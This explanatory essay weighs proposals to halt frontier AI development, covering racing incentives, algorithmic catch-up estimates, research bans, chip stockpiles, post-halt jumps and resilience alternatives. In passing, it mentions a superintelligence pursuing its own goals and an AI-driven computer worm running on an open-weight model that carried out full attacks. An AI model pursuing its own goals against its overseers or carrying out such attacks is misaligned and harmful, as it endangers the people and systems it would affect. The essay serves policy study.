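Slow or unreliable news of a rival's stop changes the result. If the news arrives much too late, both companies may keep racing until disaster is certain. If it arrives fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. The result also depends on how much each company trusts its rival to be willing to stop at all. With low trust they always race to disaster, and with high trust they rarely do. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster news can at first make an early stop less likely, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

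Partial monitoring may not bring even a partial benefit. Its effect also depends on what the monitors can see. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that rivals have more trouble sustaining a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Checking only released models would therefore not be enough.

The model has two companies that agree about the size of the risk, while real developers disagree widely about it. Fudenberg and Koh's result for instant news extends to more than two companies, but nobody could watch hundreds of small groups that closely.

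### How soon outsiders could catch up

Suppose an order freezes the frontier, and a group outside its reach has a thousandth of the frontier's computing power. If the frozen model took 10^26 calculations, the group could do 10^23, or about a year's work for eight H100s. Without more chips, it needs algorithms that are 1,000 times as efficient. The time this takes is

years = ln(1,000) / ln(yearly improvement)

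The yearly improvements here are assumptions, though each is close to a published estimate.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to match the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 |
| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 3.0 |

If the same money also buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the times fall to about 10, 5 and 2.7 years.

A halt might slow improvement in algorithms, because small groups learn from large ones. If algorithms improved threefold a year for two years, while groups worked through what the labs had already released, and 1.5-fold a year after that, catching up would take almost 14 years. At a steady threefold rate, it would take 6.3. Lower rates may also be more realistic from the start, since some past gains appeared only in large training runs.

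Matching the best models that existed when the halt began may do little harm if people were already using models of that quality safely. The danger arises if a group goes further, or if those models could already speed up AI research and many groups can suddenly run their own versions. So the fourth premise is stronger if the halt starts early.

Scher and colleagues describe the same problem for inspectors. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink threefold each year to give the same protection. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would exceed the limit, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress can also be sudden. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer alone equaled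 about two years of average progress.

### Limits on research and publishing

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training, although they think this is normally a bad idea. Their treaty would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Governments would have to stop people from doing, publishing, teaching or funding the prohibited research. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

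Limits on publishing could have a large effect on a network of groups. If all eleven groups in the example kept working but each learned only half as much from the others, the reproduction number would fall from 1.1 to 0.85, a bigger drop than stopping three groups would cause. But these limits would not stop a lab whose internal feedback is above 1.

The case that governments could enforce such limits depends on how few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments could pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

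These numbers leave out AI agents, which let people with less training run serious experiments, though experienced people still have to choose the research direction. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could instruct their models not to help with prohibited research, but this works only while the developer controls the model.

A ban would also be hard to reconcile with free speech. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have in 1979, but the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to describe how the hydrogen bomb works. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and restrict ideas with many more harmless uses.

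### When a halt ends

Anything a halt does not stop can build up during the halt. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, but researchers keep improving algorithms 1.5-fold a year and factories keep expanding the stock of chips 2.5-fold a year. When the ban ends, labs have 6.25 times the chips and 2.25 times the efficiency, so they can train with about 14 times as much effective computing power. The first new training run could bring about two years of progress at once. Developers would have skipped the intermediate models, where they might have found problems while those problems were still manageable.

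If governments also froze the stock of chips, the jump would be 2.25-fold. If they stopped the research too, there would be almost no jump. The draft treaty lets its council cap chip production partly so that no country can stockpile chips, withdraw and build superintelligence before others can respond.

Scher and colleagues' proposal does not require anyone to destroy existing chips, because doing so would deprive people of today's AI. They accept the risk that a country might withdraw with its data centres intact and quickly develop the AI that the halt is meant to prevent. If it had to rebuild the chip industry first, that might take a decade or more.

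Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could check fairly easily. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if existing chips and research were left unrestricted. That looks optimistic, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in ten years today's chips would do what now takes 59,000 times as many. A fixed stock of chips would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, but nobody knows by how much.

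A fixed end date would give every lab a reason to prepare for a race the day after. The draft treaty sets no date and instead suggests conditions for ending the halt, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments could also raise the training limit in small steps and test the new models each time, which would make the jump in capability more gradual. But if governments disagreed about whether the conditions had been met, the halt might go on indefinitely, or end when one of them left the treaty.

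### Putting resilience first

Some researchers think society should not rely on a halt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They want society to prepare with a range of defences, and write that "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central." Resilience here means being able to withstand attacks, accidents and economic disruption, for example through better computer security.

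They also think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits AI's effects more than its capabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI resembles electricity and the internet more than a new species. On this view, even very rapid improvement in the labs would take time to transform the rest of society. Kapoor and his co-authors say that some of the AI industry's harshest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives in assuming that more capable AI will overcome every other obstacle.

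They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to making it the main defence or to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers.

A halt would not remove models that are already public, which strengthens the argument that it would not hold. Clark describes a prototype computer worm that runs on an open-weight model from 2025, needs only one chip and carried out a full attack in about 37% of attempts. An order to the company that released the model would not stop the worm, though better computer security might.

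Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not always be possible. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first, for example when AI can break into important systems before anyone has secured them. A very fast acceleration would make that period more dangerous, because defences often depend on people who cannot work any faster.

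Governments can pursue more than one approach. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the Institute for Progress has published 23 policy ideas, which include both verification technology and resilience. Better computer security is useful with or without a halt, and it also protects against groups that a halt order fails to reach. It is much less clear what kind of resilience would protect people from a superintelligence that pursued its own goals, the danger that Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent.
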